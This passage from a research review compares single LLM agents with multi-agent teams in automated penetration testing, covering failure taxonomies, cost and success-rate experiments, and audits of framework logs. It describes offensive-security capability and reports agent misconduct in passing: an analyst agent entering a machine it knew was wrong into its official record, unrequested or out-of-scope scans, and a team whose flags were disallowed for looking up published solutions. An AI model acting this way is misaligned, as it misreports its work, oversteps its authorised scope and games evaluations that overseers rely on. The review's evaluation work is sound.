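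However, the rates may not apply to penetration testing. Agents in a debate all work on the same question, while penetration-testing agents mostly work on different ones and pass results through files and summaries. Pitre and colleagues say that their traces do not fully cover shared records, heavy tool use or long tasks.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to penetration testing in one respect, because each agent had an isolated workspace with private documents and credentials. Each agent also acted for a different person or organisation, such as a buyer or a seller. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs and found no counterpart in MAST for seven of them.

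Several of the 20 describe penetration-testing problems more precisely than MAST does:

- Scope distortion occurs when a delegated task omits, changes or broadens a constraint that came from above. The nearest MAST mode is disobeying the task specification.
- Temporal-validity failure occurs when an agent gets wrong the time at which an approval, a policy or a withdrawal of authority takes effect. MAST has no counterpart.
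- Lineage discontinuity occurs when nobody can trace an action back to the instruction that authorised it. MAST has no counterpart for this either, though a tester who has to prove that a login was authorised would care about it a good deal.
- Delegation without integration occurs when an agent asks for information, receives it and does not use it. In one run, a coordinator obtained a legal approval with its conditions and never passed it to the agent that had to record the decision.

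The runs also suggest that a manager should not count on agents to check each other. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. Agents that noticed a contradiction did not always act on it. In a simulated security incident, an analyst agent objected with evidence that the lead agent had isolated the wrong machine. When the lead refused to change the target, the analyst entered the wrong machine in its own official record.

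They tagged the traces mostly by automated means, and they make claims only about which failures occur, not how often. Their conclusion that step repetition requires a shared process, and does not arise when each agent has its own context, also fits penetration testing badly. Two reconnaissance agents can both scan FS-02 because neither can see what the other has done.

### Expired passwords, locked accounts and lost scope limits

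Suppose the reconnaissance agent passes on everything, including that the password will change at 02:00, and the manager puts the file server at the end of a long queue. The exploitation agent tries the password at 02:10 and the login fails. No agent withheld information, repeated a step or skipped a check. An auditor could call this disobeying the task specification, but only if the task included the deadline. If the company had changed the password early without telling anyone, no agent would have made a mistake. Temporal-validity failure is a closer match, but its definition concerns authority and approvals, so it would better fit an agent that keeps testing after the authorised period ends than one that holds an expired password.

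Agents can lock an account together even if none of them repeats a step or comes near the login limit on its own. Suppose the company locks any account after five failed logins, and three agents each try two different wrong passwords on the same account. Together they exceed the limit and lock it. To prevent this, the team needs a shared count of failed attempts. In most of the tasks behind MAST, extra attempts waste time and money but don't change the problem being solved. In a penetration test, they can block a route into the system for the whole team and lock out the client's own software.

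The manager can lose the payroll exclusion in two ways. If it leaves the exclusion out of a task, the failure is information withholding. The specialist that then scans PAY-01 has not disobeyed any instruction it received, although the team as a whole has violated its instructions. If the manager instead weakens the exclusion to "take care around PAY-01", the failure is scope distortion.

A defender of MAST could reply that none of these events is a new failure mode. On this view, an expired password is a cause outside the team, a locked account is a consequence of agents not sharing their attempts, and an unauthorised scan is a consequence of withholding information. A taxonomy that added a mode for every cause and consequence would never be finished. Cemri and colleagues do not claim that their taxonomy is exhaustive, and they deliberately focused on patterns that better system design could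 reduce.

The reply works well for the omitted exclusion, where an auditor can point to the agent that had the fact and left it out, and for an account locked by repeats of the same refused login. It is weaker for the queued password and the six different attempts, because no single agent's behaviour matches any of the definitions. In both cases the team mismanaged something its members shared, either time or a limit on attempts. The reply also does not account for severity, since MAST gives the same label to an agent that scans a forbidden payroll server and one that gives a program the wrong file name.

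Tests of MAST's coverage elsewhere have found large gaps, though they are hard to interpret. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures that developers had reported on GitHub into 65 types, and 63% of the reports fell into types with no MAST counterpart. Many of these reports concern building and maintaining software, which MAST was never meant to cover. Matching by type was also unreliable. When the researchers checked 50 reports individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them, whereas matching by type had put the number at 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 reports. The study also found that MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

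*When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) objects that MAST does not cover failures that occur without a crash, an unfinished task or another outward sign. The objection is only partly fair, since Cemri and colleagues also found failures in runs that succeeded. But annotators can label a failure only if something in the trace shows it, and the trace may look normal when a team of agents never examines a vulnerable server.

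Researchers can adapt MAST, as *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) did for single agents that operate a computer through its screen. It dropped the modes that need several agents, reinterpreted communication failures as information lost between one agent's steps, and added a category for misreading the screen. A version for penetration testing could keep the 14 modes, add misrouting and scope distortion, and record separately which fact was lost, when it stopped being valid and what harm followed.

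Anyone who applies a general taxonomy to penetration testing should quote its definitions as well as its mode numbers. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried to match three forecasting failures to MAST and found that one did not fit cleanly. It chose mode 2.4 as the closest match and described that mode as agents reaching different interpretations of the same target, but mode 2.4 in MAST is information withholding.

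### Penetration-testing studies that use MAST

Most penetration-testing researchers who analyse failures have made their own categories. Yu and colleagues did so, as did *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026). Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025), in *From Capabilities to Performance*, cite MAST only in their conclusion, where they say their findings agree with it. Their own analysis separates failures from causes, as the defender of MAST would recommend. They attribute 68% of looping to the lack of an explicit stop condition and 22% to agents not sharing memory. In MAST, the same looping could count as step repetition or as unawareness of termination conditions, and neither label would identify which of the two causes was responsible.

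Somma, Großpointner and colleagues (2026) applied MAST labels to their own runs in *Environment-Grounded Multi-Agent Workflow for Autonomous Penetration Testing*. They built a system of three agents (a Planner, an Executor and a Memory Agent) that share a map of the network, and tested it on a small simulated robot network. They compared it with an earlier system, HackSynth, using four language models and five runs of each.

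Somma and colleagues used three of the 14 labels. HackSynth's agents repeated similar scans after failing (step repetition), and they scanned only common ports when the task called for a full scan (reasoning-action mismatch). In the new system, one model started vulnerability scans that nobody had asked for (task derailment). Somma and colleagues give no counts for the labels and no measure of agreement between annotators, so their results illustrate the failure modes but don't show how common they are or how reliably people can recognise them. An agent working alone could also have made all three mistakes.

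The failure in their runs that looks most like a handoff problem has no label. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the Planner, the new system failed in four of five runs to identify the service that gave access to the robot network, although the scan results included the relevant port. This was information withholding if the Memory Agent left the port out of what it gave the Planner, or ignoring another agent's input if the Planner received the port and overlooked it.

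## Controlled comparisons of single agents and teams

Researchers compare a single agent with a team by giving both the same model, tools and targets, then measuring what each finds and what it costs. This tests whether one agent would have done any better, which a failure label on a team's trace doesn't show. Extra agents helped in some of these experiments and wasted money in others, largely because they did different jobs in different experiments.

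### Five designs on twenty small targets

*Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026), by the developers of MAPTA, is the broadest comparison. David and Gervais built 20 practice targets: ten web services and ten compiled programs that accept network connections. Each target has one planted vulnerability, and no two are of the same type. They tested five designs with three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2). Each design attacked every target twice with each model, once with the source code and once with only the live service, for a total of 600 runs, or 120 per design.

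The prompts, tools and limits on each run stayed the same, and only the organisation of the agents changed:

- The single agent writes an ordered list of suspected vulnerabilities and tests them in turn until one works.
- Three independent agents each do the same job without communicating, and the system keeps the best result.
- In the voting design, three agents scan the target separately and each votes for the vulnerability it thinks most likely. The system tests the winner and, if that fails, the runner-up.
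- In the central-manager design, a planner writes an ordered list but sends only the top item to an exploitation specialist. If the specialist succeeds, a validator checks the result again.
- The hybrid has two branches. One tests the planner's top suspicion and the other tests an alternative, and the system keeps the stronger result.

A finding counts as validated only if the agent named the right type of vulnerability and demonstrated it on the running target. The table gives median times to the first validated finding.

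| Design | Validated findings in 120 runs | Time | Cost per validated finding | Cost per run | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61 (50.8%) | 53 s | $0.058 | $0.029 | – |
| Three independent agents | 77 (64.2%) | 112 s | $0.143 | $0.092 | 211% |
| Voting | 55 (45.8%) | 98 s | $0.212 | $0.097 | 230% |
| Central manager | 44 (36.7%) | 111 s | $0.115 | $0.042 | 43% |
| Hybrid | 62 (51.7%) | 169 s | $0.155 | $0.080 | 172% |

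The last two columns follow from the others. Multiplying the single agent's 61 findings by $0.058 per finding gives $3.54 for its 120 runs, or about $0.029 per run. The same calculation for every design gives a total of $40.88, which matches the bill that David and Gervais report. The overhead column uses the formula given earlier, with money in place of computation.

The independent agents found 16 more vulnerabilities than the single agent and spent $7.47 more, so each additional finding cost about $0.47, eight times the single agent's average. With an overhead of 211%, the team would have had to find 3.1 times as many vulnerabilities as the single agent to match its cost per finding, but it found 1.26 times as many. Even so, $0.47 is very little to pay for a real vulnerability. The hybrid is much harder to justify because it spent $6.07 more than the single agent for one additional finding.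 The voting and central-manager designs cost more than the single agent and found fewer vulnerabilities.

Independent agents helped mostly in the harder half of the experiment, without source code. There they raised the success rate from 33.3% to 53.3% (95% confidence interval for the difference, 8 to 33 percentage points). With source code, they raised it from 68.3% to 75.0% (95% interval, 0 to 15 points), so the real gain there could be close to zero.

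Some of the experiment's other conditions mattered more than how the agents were organised. Across all designs, the success rate was 67.0% with source code and 32.7% without it. It was 74.3% on web services and 25.3% on compiled programs. The choice of model changed the success rate by less than five percentage points, although GPT-5.2 cost more than five times as much per finding as Kimi K2.

### Why three agents fell short of 88%

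If each of three agents had a separate 50.8% chance of success on every run, at least one of them would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.508)³ ≈ 88%.

The independent team reached 64.2%. Its agents never exchanged messages, so they could not have misled one another and must instead have tended to fail on the same targets.

David and Gervais's results for individual targets support this. They tested 40 combinations of target and access (with or without source code), running each once with every pairing of five designs and three models, for 15 runs per combination. Every run failed in 11 combinations and succeeded in another 11, so the choice of design could have affected the outcome in only the remaining 18, which account for 54 of each design's 120 runs.

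In those 54 runs, the single agent succeeded 28 times (52%) and the independent team 44 times (81%). With a 52% chance of success on each try, at least one of three independent tries would succeed about 89% of the time. Adding back the runs where success or failure was certain gives an expected rate of 67.5% over all 120 runs, close to the team's actual 64.2%. Nearly all of the shortfall from 88% therefore comes from targets that were either very easy or too hard. The calculation slightly favors this explanation because it sorts the targets after seeing the results, but the pattern is clear.

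All 11 of the hopeless combinations involve compiled programs. In four of them, the agents had the source code and named the right vulnerability in 49 of 60 runs, but never produced a validated exploit. A second or third agent with the same model and tools would probably get stuck at the same point. The obstacle might be the model's skill, the tools, or how the benchmark checks exploits, but it is unlikely to be coordination.

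### The central manager's early commitment

Stopping too early is a simpler explanation for the central manager's poor result than handoff loss between the manager and the specialist. The single agent works down its whole list, while the central manager tests only the top item. If the planner ranks the real vulnerability second, the run fails even if every message arrives intact. The validator can't correct this because it is only allowed to recheck the vulnerability already chosen.

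The other designs fit this explanation fairly well. The central manager tests one suspicion and succeeded in 36.7% of runs. The voting design tests up to two and succeeded in 45.8%, while the hybrid also tests two and succeeded in 51.7%. The single agent can test everything on its list and succeeded in 50.8%, and the independent team has three such lists and succeeded in 64.2%. The designs differ in other ways, so the number of suspicions tested may not explain everything. David and Gervais did not include a central manager that continues down its list after a failure, which would have tested the explanation directly.

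The experiment also gave the agents very little to hand over. In the central-manager design, the main message is the type of vulnerability to test, and in the voting design it is a single vote. Each target is one service with between 15 and 44 lines of code, so there are no passwords to carry between machines, no login sessions that might expire, and no neighbouring off-limits server to avoid. David and Gervais kept the targets small to make the designs easier to compare. They also ran 60 tests on two programs of more than 10,000 lines each, but excluded these from the main results. Their comparison provides good evidence about how many possibilities a team should test before it stops, but it provides very little about how well agents preserve credentials or scope limits during a handoff.

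### A single agent with several attempts

David and Gervais ran each combination of design, model, target and access only once, so they have no separate result for a single agent with three attempts. For three of the four teams, one attempt cost about as much as three single-agent attempts would.

However, the independent team is nearly equivalent to repeated runs of the single agent, because its three agents have the same instructions, follow the single agent's procedure, and never communicate. Its success rate, the highest of any team in the experiment, is therefore evidence for repeated attempts and doesn't show whether coordination helps or hurts. The independent team is also a fairer baseline for the hybrid, which cost $0.080 per run and succeeded in 51.7% of runs. The independent team cost a little over a cent more per run and succeeded in 64.2%.

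Repeated attempts help only if the team can identify the successful one. The independent team selects validated results over unvalidated ones, and exploits on these targets are quick to check. In a real penetration test, three attempts might produce three confident reports, and a manager who chose the most confident could easily choose a false one.

*Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) measured repeated attempts directly by running Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent, twice on each of the 104 XBOW web challenges. Codex used GPT-5 and had no special instructions for security work. It solved 70 challenges (67.3%) in each attempt, with 59 solved both times and 81 (77.9%) solved at least once. Two independent attempts at equally hard challenges would together have solved about 89%, so these failures also cluster on hard tasks.

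Dhakal and colleagues compare this with the 76.9% that MAPTA scored using the same model. They attribute the 9.6-point gap between MAPTA and one attempt by Codex to MAPTA's specialised architecture, which they describe as multi-agent. But MAPTA's Coordinator worked alone on those challenges, so the gap is between two single agents with different instructions and tools, and it can't measure the value of a team. The two scores also come from separate studies. Dhakal and colleagues did not rerun MAPTA, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges before using them.

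Two attempts by Codex matched MAPTA's score but cost about $0.53 per challenge, compared with $0.21 for MAPTA. Most of the waste came from failed attempts, which cost $0.51 on average, compared with $0.15 for successful ones, because an agent with no workable idea tends to keep going until its budget runs out. A second agent that recognised dead ends could save a good deal of money, even if it never found a vulnerability itself.

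A newer model reduced the room for improvement far more than a second attempt did. With GPT-5.5, the same unmodified agent solved 96 of the 104 challenges in each attempt. A team could solve at most eight more, so this benchmark can no longer show much difference between one agent and several.

### Adding an evaluator and a planner

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second agent can save money by stopping bad ideas. The researchers chose 30 XBOW challenges and solved them all by hand so that they could tell where an agent went wrong. They then built a team one role at a time, using GPT-5 throughout and running each design three times per challenge.

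The simplest design is a single Executor that explores the website, makes a plan and carries it out. The next design adds an Evaluator, which scores each action before the Executor takes it and can send the action back with advice. The full team adds a Planner, which first explores the site with a reconnaissance component, then gives a written plan to the other two agents.

| Design | Challenges solved at least once | Successful runs | Solved in all three runs | Average cost | Average time |
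|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | 19 of 30 | 45 of 90 | 12 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and Evaluator | 19 of 30 | 50 of 90 | 14 | $0.64 | 799 s |
| Planner, Executor and Evaluator | 19 of 30 | 53 of 90 | 16 | $0.59 | 926 s |

The additional agents made the system more likely to solve a given challenge on any one attempt, but did not increase the number of challenges it could solve. On the 19 challenges that each design solved at least once, the success rate rose from 79% for the Executor to 88% with the Evaluator and 93% for the full team. The total gain is eight runs on a set of only 30 challenges, so some of it could be luck.

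The full team also cost 34% less than the single agent, or about $1.00 per successful run instead of $1.80. But it took 175% longer, because the Planner and Evaluator have to run even when the challenge is easy.

The full team solves about as many challenges in one attempt as the Executor would in two. The team solves 17.7, and a rough estimate for the Executor, based on how many challenges it solved once, twice or three times, is 17.3 on average. The team costs $0.59 per challenge, while two attempts by the Executor cost up to $1.80. In David and Gervais's experiment, by contrast, repeating the single agent's work was a better use of money than running the hybrid.

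Most of the saving came from runs that failed. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every design. When the Executor worked alone and failed, it often ran to the 50-step limit, while the full team usually stopped at around 40. In one failed run, the lone Executor found a way past a website's input filter at step 31, then ignored it and spent the rest of the run searching image files for the flag. Bouchari and colleagues argue that a written plan discourages this. The size of the saving depends on the step limit, however. If the single agent had been cut off at 30 steps, its failures would have cost much less.

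#### Loops between the Executor and the Evaluator

An Evaluator that can reject actions can cause a loop in which the Executor keeps proposing actions and the Evaluator keeps rejecting them. Bouchari and colleagues report signs of such loops in the two-agent design. On easy challenges, the Evaluator rejected about one action in a solved run and three in an unsolved one. The numbers were about three and seven on medium-difficulty challenges, and four and seven on hard ones.

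The unsolved runs were also longer, which accounts for most of the difference. On medium challenges, solved runs averaged 22 steps and unsolved runs 44, so rejections per step were similar (14% and 16%). On easy challenges, the rate was lower in unsolved runs (6%) than in solved ones (11%). The averages therefore don't show that the Evaluator became more likely to reject proposals when the team was failing. Establishing a loop would require reading the traces to see whether the same proposal kept coming back.

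The Executor may go ahead with an action after the Evaluator has rejected it three times. This prevents an endless dispute over one action, but the pair could still spend the whole run on a series of similar bad ideas.

In the two-agent design, the Evaluator judges each action without seeing the full history of the run. It can tell whether an action is sensible in itself, but not reliably whether it follows from earlier discoveries. This handoff loss is part of the design, and the Planner partly compensates for it by giving the Evaluator a plan to check actions against.

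#### Why the ceiling stayed at 19

The Planner named the right vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges. The team solved 19 of these, so it failed on four vulnerabilities that it had correctly identified and on seven that it never recognised.

Three of the four identified failures were cross-site scripting challenges, in which the attacker makes a web page run a script in a visitor's browser. The agents had no browser, so they could not finish the attack. The seven unrecognised vulnerabilities included flaws in how a business process works, which the agents missed because they were looking for common technical mistakes. Adding an agent with a different role but the same model and tools would not obviously help with either problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also solved 19 challenges and struggled with the same kinds of challenge. It can create its own helpers but rarely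 did so.

#### A reviewer on more complex machines

Li and colleagues tested a related role, a Reviewer that works out why an action failed, on Hack The Box machines, where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. Their system, MazeRunner, also has a Strategist that plans and an Executor that acts. When they removed the Reviewer, the share of subtasks completed fell from 73.5% to 51.5%, and token use rose by more than 80%, because the Executor kept returning to dead ends.

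In normal operation, the Executor uses 75% to 95% of MazeRunner's tokens, and planning and review use the rest. If the Executor would have used the same number on its own, planning and review would add an overhead of 5% to 33%. Token use rose without the Reviewer, which suggests that, like Bouchari and colleagues' Evaluator, it saved more tokens than it used. But Li and colleagues tested this on only five machines, and choosing ones that the complete system had already broken into favours that system.

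### A manager that chooses among specialists

In the experiments by Bouchari and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, the manager has only one agent to send into the target. In HPTSA, an older system, the manager chooses among six specialists, so HPTSA offers the best evidence on misrouting.

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026) first appeared in 2024, when GPT-4 was the strongest model it used. In its system, a planner explores a website and decides what looks promising. A team manager then chooses among six specialists: four that each focus on a particular type of web attack, one that runs an automated scanner, and one generalist. The manager reads each specialist's report and can send the same specialist back with better instructions.

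Zhu and colleagues tested HPTSA on 14 real vulnerabilities in open-source web software, all published after GPT-4's training data ended. The agents received no description of the vulnerability. HPTSA succeeded in 18% of runs and exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities at least once in five attempts. Its success rate per run was 4.3 times that of a single GPT-4 agent, and it exploited twice as many vulnerabilities over five attempts. A run cost $4.39 on average, or about $24 per successful exploit.

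They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the specialists with a single general agent cut the success rate per run by a factor of 2.1, and so did taking away the specialists' reference documents. Removing the planner and manager and choosing specialists at random cut it by a factor of 13.

That last result shows how much a team of specialists can lose when nobody directs it, but it overstates the effect of misrouting alone, because removing the planner also deprived the specialists of its exploration of the site and its instructions. The factor of 13 also rests on very few successes. With five runs on each of 14 vulnerabilities, the published ratios are consistent with 13 successes for the full system, three for the single agent and one for random choice. One more success for random choice would have halved the factor.

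Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the manager chose the wrong specialist, but they describe a case that shows why this would be difficult to count. On a website with two vulnerabilities, the manager first used the cross-site scripting specialist, which found one of them on its third run. The manager then used the database specialist, which failed three times. Based on those failures, the manager identified the administration page as worth examining and gave the next specialist a narrower task there. That specialist found the remaining vulnerability on its first run.

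Under the definition used here, the three database runs are exploration rather than misrouting. They found nothing, and the site's two vulnerabilities were of other types, but the manager could not have determined this in advance. The specialist had the right tools for the task it received, and the manager used the failed runs to write a better task. The runs would be misrouting if the manager had already had evidence pointing to a different specialist, or if it had sent the same specialist back without using the results of the failure.

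HPTSA did not improve with o3, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length, and succeeded in 16% of runs. In 30% of its attempts, the agents copied commands from their reference documents without adapting them to the website. The same documents had doubled GPT-4's success rate, so a division of work that suits one model may have to change for another.

### Why the results differ

The single agents in these experiments had different stopping rules. David and Gervais's single agent stopped when it reached the end of its list, so a team had little waste to remove and its messages mostly added expense. Bouchari and colleagues' Executor could continue for 50 steps, and an Evaluator that kept it on course saved more than it cost. The results can both be correct, because a team saves money when the single agent would otherwise waste a lot of it.

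The single agents also differed in skill. HPTSA's single GPT-4 agent almost always failed, and the team succeeded four times as often. In David and Gervais's experiment, extra agents raised the success rate by 20 percentage points where the single agent succeeded a third of the time, and by 7 points where it succeeded two-thirds of the time. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that teams help less when one agent already does well, although HPTSA's extra agents were coordinated specialists, while those in David and Gervais's experiment only provided more attempts.

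Whether a team appears to help also depends on the measure. In Bouchari and colleagues' comparison, using a team of agents made no difference to the number of challenges solved at least once in three attempts, but it made a modest difference to the number of successful runs. On tasks outside security, *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) also found no significant gain in accuracy from a planner and critic, at 1.8 times the cost.

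None of these comparisons required agents to pass credentials around a network of many machines. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* points out that such networks are expensive to build and maintain. They cost far more than single websites or small programs, and a fair comparison needs many runs on each network.

One small experiment, in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), did use a network. It tested three versions of a CAI-based attacker on Dante, a Hack The Box practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags, where some machines can be reached only through others. In the first version, a single agent did everything. In the second, a main agent created helpers that worked in parallel with separate contexts. The third version also let the helpers talk to each other. In both versions with helpers, the main agent decided how many to create.

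With Claude Opus 4.6 and about eight hours per run, the best run of each version captured 14 verified flags. The communicating team had captured 19, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues disallowed five because it had looked up published solutions. With the older Claude Opus 4.5, the single agent captured eight flags and the team with separate contexts captured six.

Communication may have helped the team even though the scores were equal. The researchers report only the best run of each version, and luck played a large part on this network because lost connections and stalled tools ended eight of the ten single-agent runs with Opus 4.5 early, with one flag or none. The team might also have found some flags faster, then lost the time it saved to duplicated scanning or poor handoffs. It might be possible to distinguish these possibilities using logs of the agents' actions, but not from the number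 of flags alone.

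## What audits of open-source frameworks' logs found

For *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng and colleagues ran 13 open-source penetration-testing frameworks on the same targets with the same model. Why a team missed some flags can't be explained by the number it captured, so more than 15 security researchers and students spent over four months reading the logs by hand.

### Fifteen systems on 22 web challenges

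The targets were 22 of the 104 XBOW web challenges (nine easy, nine medium and four hard). Peng and colleagues also tested two baselines, the general coding agents Claude Code and Kimi CLI, each with a short prompt and a set of security tools. All 15 systems used the model DeepSeek-V3.2 and attempted each of the 22 challenges twice, which produced 660 logs for the main comparison.

Each success earned 2 points on an easy challenge, 3 on a medium one and 5 on a hard one, so a perfect score over two runs was 2 × (9×2 + 9×3 + 4×5) = 130. The last column of the table is calculated from these points.

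| System | Organisation in practice | Score | Successes in 44 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTFSOLVER | Explorer, then parallel workers | 88 | 34 |
| LuaN1ao | Planners, executor and reviewer sharing two graphs | 83 | 30 |
| XBow-Comp | Single agent | 77 | 30 |
| SickHackShark | Main agent and three specialists with shared notes | 77 | 29 |
| Kimi CLI baseline | Single agent | 72 | 29 |
| Claude Code baseline | Single agent | 69 | 27 |
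| Tinyctfer | Single agent | 68 | 27 |
| CyberStrike | Single agent | 55 | 23 |
| newmapta | Manager and three specialists | 54 | 23 |
| H-Pentest | Executor with three advisers | 48 | 20 |
| Cruiser | Decision agent, reviewer and note-taker | 42 | 17 |
| CHYing | Adviser, main agent and two specialists | 40 | 17 |
| sub-agent | Planner and executor | 32 | 13 |
| VulnBot | Three fixed phases | 27 | 12 |
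| PentestGPT (automated version) | Planner with a task tree | 18 | 9 |

XBow-Comp and CyberStrike each include a second agent, but neither called it in these runs. CyberStrike's second agent summarises long histories, and no run lasted long enough to need it. Peng and colleagues therefore counted both frameworks as single agents, along with Tinyctfer. Sorting the frameworks by their documentation would have wrongly put XBow-Comp and CyberStrike in the multi-agent group.

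The three single-agent frameworks averaged 67 points and the ten teams averaged 51. Peng and colleagues conclude that single agents did better than most teams, which is true of this set. The teams' scores ranged from 18 to 88, and both the best and worst systems were teams. That 70-point range is much larger than the 16-point gap between the two averages.

Small gaps in the table mean little. LuaN1ao and XBow-Comp each succeeded in 30 runs, and LuaN1ao scored six points more only because more of its successes came on harder challenges. XBow-Comp leads the Kimi baseline by five points, the value of one hard success. The paper's figures for that baseline also disagree. The baseline's score of 72 implies 17 easy and 11 medium successes, but a table of running times lists 16 and 13, which would make the score 76.

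### Faults in the weaker teams

In CHYing, an adviser suggests plans, a main agent decides what to do, and two specialists do it. One specialist writes and runs Python scripts, and the other operates a standard collection of security tools. Tasks go to the script writer by default unless the main agent asks for the tool specialist. In the logs, it rarely did, so the agents relied mostly on scripts.

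A reader of the trace could easily miss this form of misrouting, because a script can attempt almost any task and so no single assignment looks wrong. It becomes visible only when someone counts how often each specialist worked.

CHYing's adviser also typically offered two plans, with a confidence level for each. The main agent often took the higher-priority plan and left the other unused. Unlike the central manager in David and Gervais's experiment, which could test only one suspicion, CHYing's main agent had a second plan available. The handoff lost no information, so a better summary or a shared file would not have fixed the problem.

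H-Pentest, by contrast, gives its executor too much advice. One adviser sets the overall strategy, another watches for lack of progress, and a third suggests how to construct each attack. The executor could receive guidance from all three at the same stage. Peng and colleagues found that the suggestions sometimes conflicted, and that the executor sometimes followed one kind too closely and neglected the others.

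The fault here lies in how authority was assigned, which none of the four coordination failures defined earlier describes well. The executor received the information it needed but had no rule for deciding which adviser to follow. An auditor using MAST might record that the executor ignored another agent's input, but the advisers' instructions contradicted each other, so it had to ignore one of them. The developers could correct the fault by letting only one adviser address the executor.

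The sub-agent framework has a planner, which keeps a list of tasks, and an executor, which gets up to 15 rounds per task. When the executor failed, it didn't return enough information for the planner to identify the cause. The planner then issued a very similar task, and the executor repeated much of the same work. This continued until the executor succeeded or the resources ran out.

This is therefore a delegation loop caused by handoff loss. As with D-CIPHER's Executors, the round limit ends each attempt, but the planner can still order another. The loop lengthened even the runs that eventually succeeded. The framework's only success on a hard challenge took 801 tool calls, and its easy successes took about 49 minutes on average.

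Peng and colleagues blame the executor's reports, but the planner's limited input may also have contributed. When the planner makes a new plan, the framework gives it only the last three steps and the five most recent findings, so even a detailed failure report could be dropped after a few more steps. The published account doesn't establish whether better reports or a longer planning history would help more.

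Cruiser loses findings because the agent that saves important information to a shared file checks only every sixth round and judges only the current message. If a password appears in one message at a random point in the run, this agent has about a one-in-six chance of seeing it. Cruiser's reviewer also fills the context with overlapping plans. It proposes the next four steps each time, but the decision agent usually takes only the first before the reviewer writes four more.

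VulnBot runs in three fixed phases and had trouble recovering when an early one was incomplete. If reconnaissance missed something, agents in the later phases could rearrange their own tasks but had little information to work with. Having fewer phases doesn't solve this problem if the exploitation agent can't send the team back to collect what is missing.

### Two teams that did well

CTFSOLVER, the highest-scoring framework, avoids most of these problems by having its agents communicate very little. An Explorer agent maps the website and suggests possible weaknesses. Several identically configured workers then investigate different ones in parallel, and when one finds the flag, the framework stops the others. Peng and colleagues describe this phase as closer to independent single agents than to a collaborating team.

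CTFSOLVER's design resembles David and Gervais's three independent agents, except that its workers start from different suggestions. This should reduce duplicated scanning without requiring the workers to update each other.

Each worker has its own context and a limit of 30 rounds, so its history normally stays short without summarising. But on one hard challenge, a tool that tried many inputs in succession returned more text in a single call than fit in the model's context window, and the worker crashed.

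The limit also stops workers that are close to success. When Peng and colleagues gave CTFSOLVER a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, one worker identified the vulnerability on a medium challenge and found where to exploit it, but used up its 30 rounds before it could finish. With this model, CTFSOLVER solved no hard challenges, while XBow-Comp, which allows 100 rounds in a single context, succeeded in three of its eight hard runs.

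LuaN1ao depends much more on cooperation between its agents, which share two graphs. The task graph records which tasks are done, which remain and which depend on others. The planners change it as results arrive. The causal graph links evidence to hypotheses, hypotheses to vulnerabilities, and vulnerabilities to ways of exploiting them. The executor works on one task at a time, and a reviewer checks the result and updates the record.

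If an executor fails to log in with a password, the planner in a sub-agent design might learn only that the attempt failed. In LuaN1ao, the reviewer can attach the reason to the task and mark the affected hypothesis as doubtful, so the next planner sees why the same task would probably fail again. Peng and colleagues credit this structure with reducing information loss and repeated planning. LuaN1ao also had the most successes on hard tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2, although there were only three.

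The graphs don't guarantee that an agent will use what they contain. On one easy challenge, LuaN1ao gained a more powerful account and kept trying to go further, without returning to a useful detail it had found on the homepage. It failed both runs. The system is also slow, averaging about 54 minutes for its successes on easy challenges, compared with less than six minutes for CTFSOLVER.

### Writing a note and reading it

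Several frameworks let agents save important findings outside the context window. In the logs, agents save findings much more often than they look them up.

Tinyctfer's agent wrote notes often, as its instructions required, but Peng and colleagues found only two logs in which it read them. In one, it read the notes in the last round to write its final summary. In the other, reading the notes led it to repeat an unsuccessful attack, which wasted many tokens. CHYing's developers wrote a function for saving successful findings but never made it available to any agent, so it had no effect on the runs.

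In SickHackShark, software around the model inserts the important notes into its input at every call, so the model doesn't have to decide to read them. On a medium-difficulty challenge that required two vulnerabilities, this kept an early discovery visible until the agents needed it. Agents that share files, as MAPTA's do, could use the same method for facts that every agent must know, such as scope limits. Inserting everything this way would use too many tokens. SickHackShark's tool instructions alone take up about 7,000 tokens and may be included in every call, which would add up to 700,000 tokens over 100 calls.

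How a framework shortens its history also matters. CHYing kept only the latest ten messages when its history grew too long, and then repeated actions it had already tried. H-Pentest began summarising at 6,400 tokens, a limit that one or two long web pages could reach. Peng and colleagues point out that many clues look unimportant until a later discovery explains them, so an early summary is likely to leave them out. XBow-Comp and Tinyctfer use the built-in methods of their coding agents, which wait much longer before summarising older messages and keep recent ones in full.

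A single agent can lose details in the same way. After one failed attack, Tinyctfer recorded only that the website had blocked the attempt, although the website's response specified which input it would not accept. Tinyctfer's later steps needed that detail. The Claude Code baseline, which used the same underlying agent, kept the full response in its terminal and could adjust the next attempt.

### Tokens per call

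A team usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent does, but each call can use fewer tokens because the team's contexts are shorter. Peng and colleagues tested CTFSOLVER and XBow-Comp with four other models and recorded the average calls and tokens for successful runs. Dividing tokens by calls gives the average size of a call. The table shows the results on medium challenges.

| Model | Tokens per call, CTFSOLVER | Tokens per call, XBow-Comp | Tokens per success, CTFSOLVER | Tokens per success, XBow-Comp | CTFSOLVER's overhead |
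|---|---|---|---|---|---|
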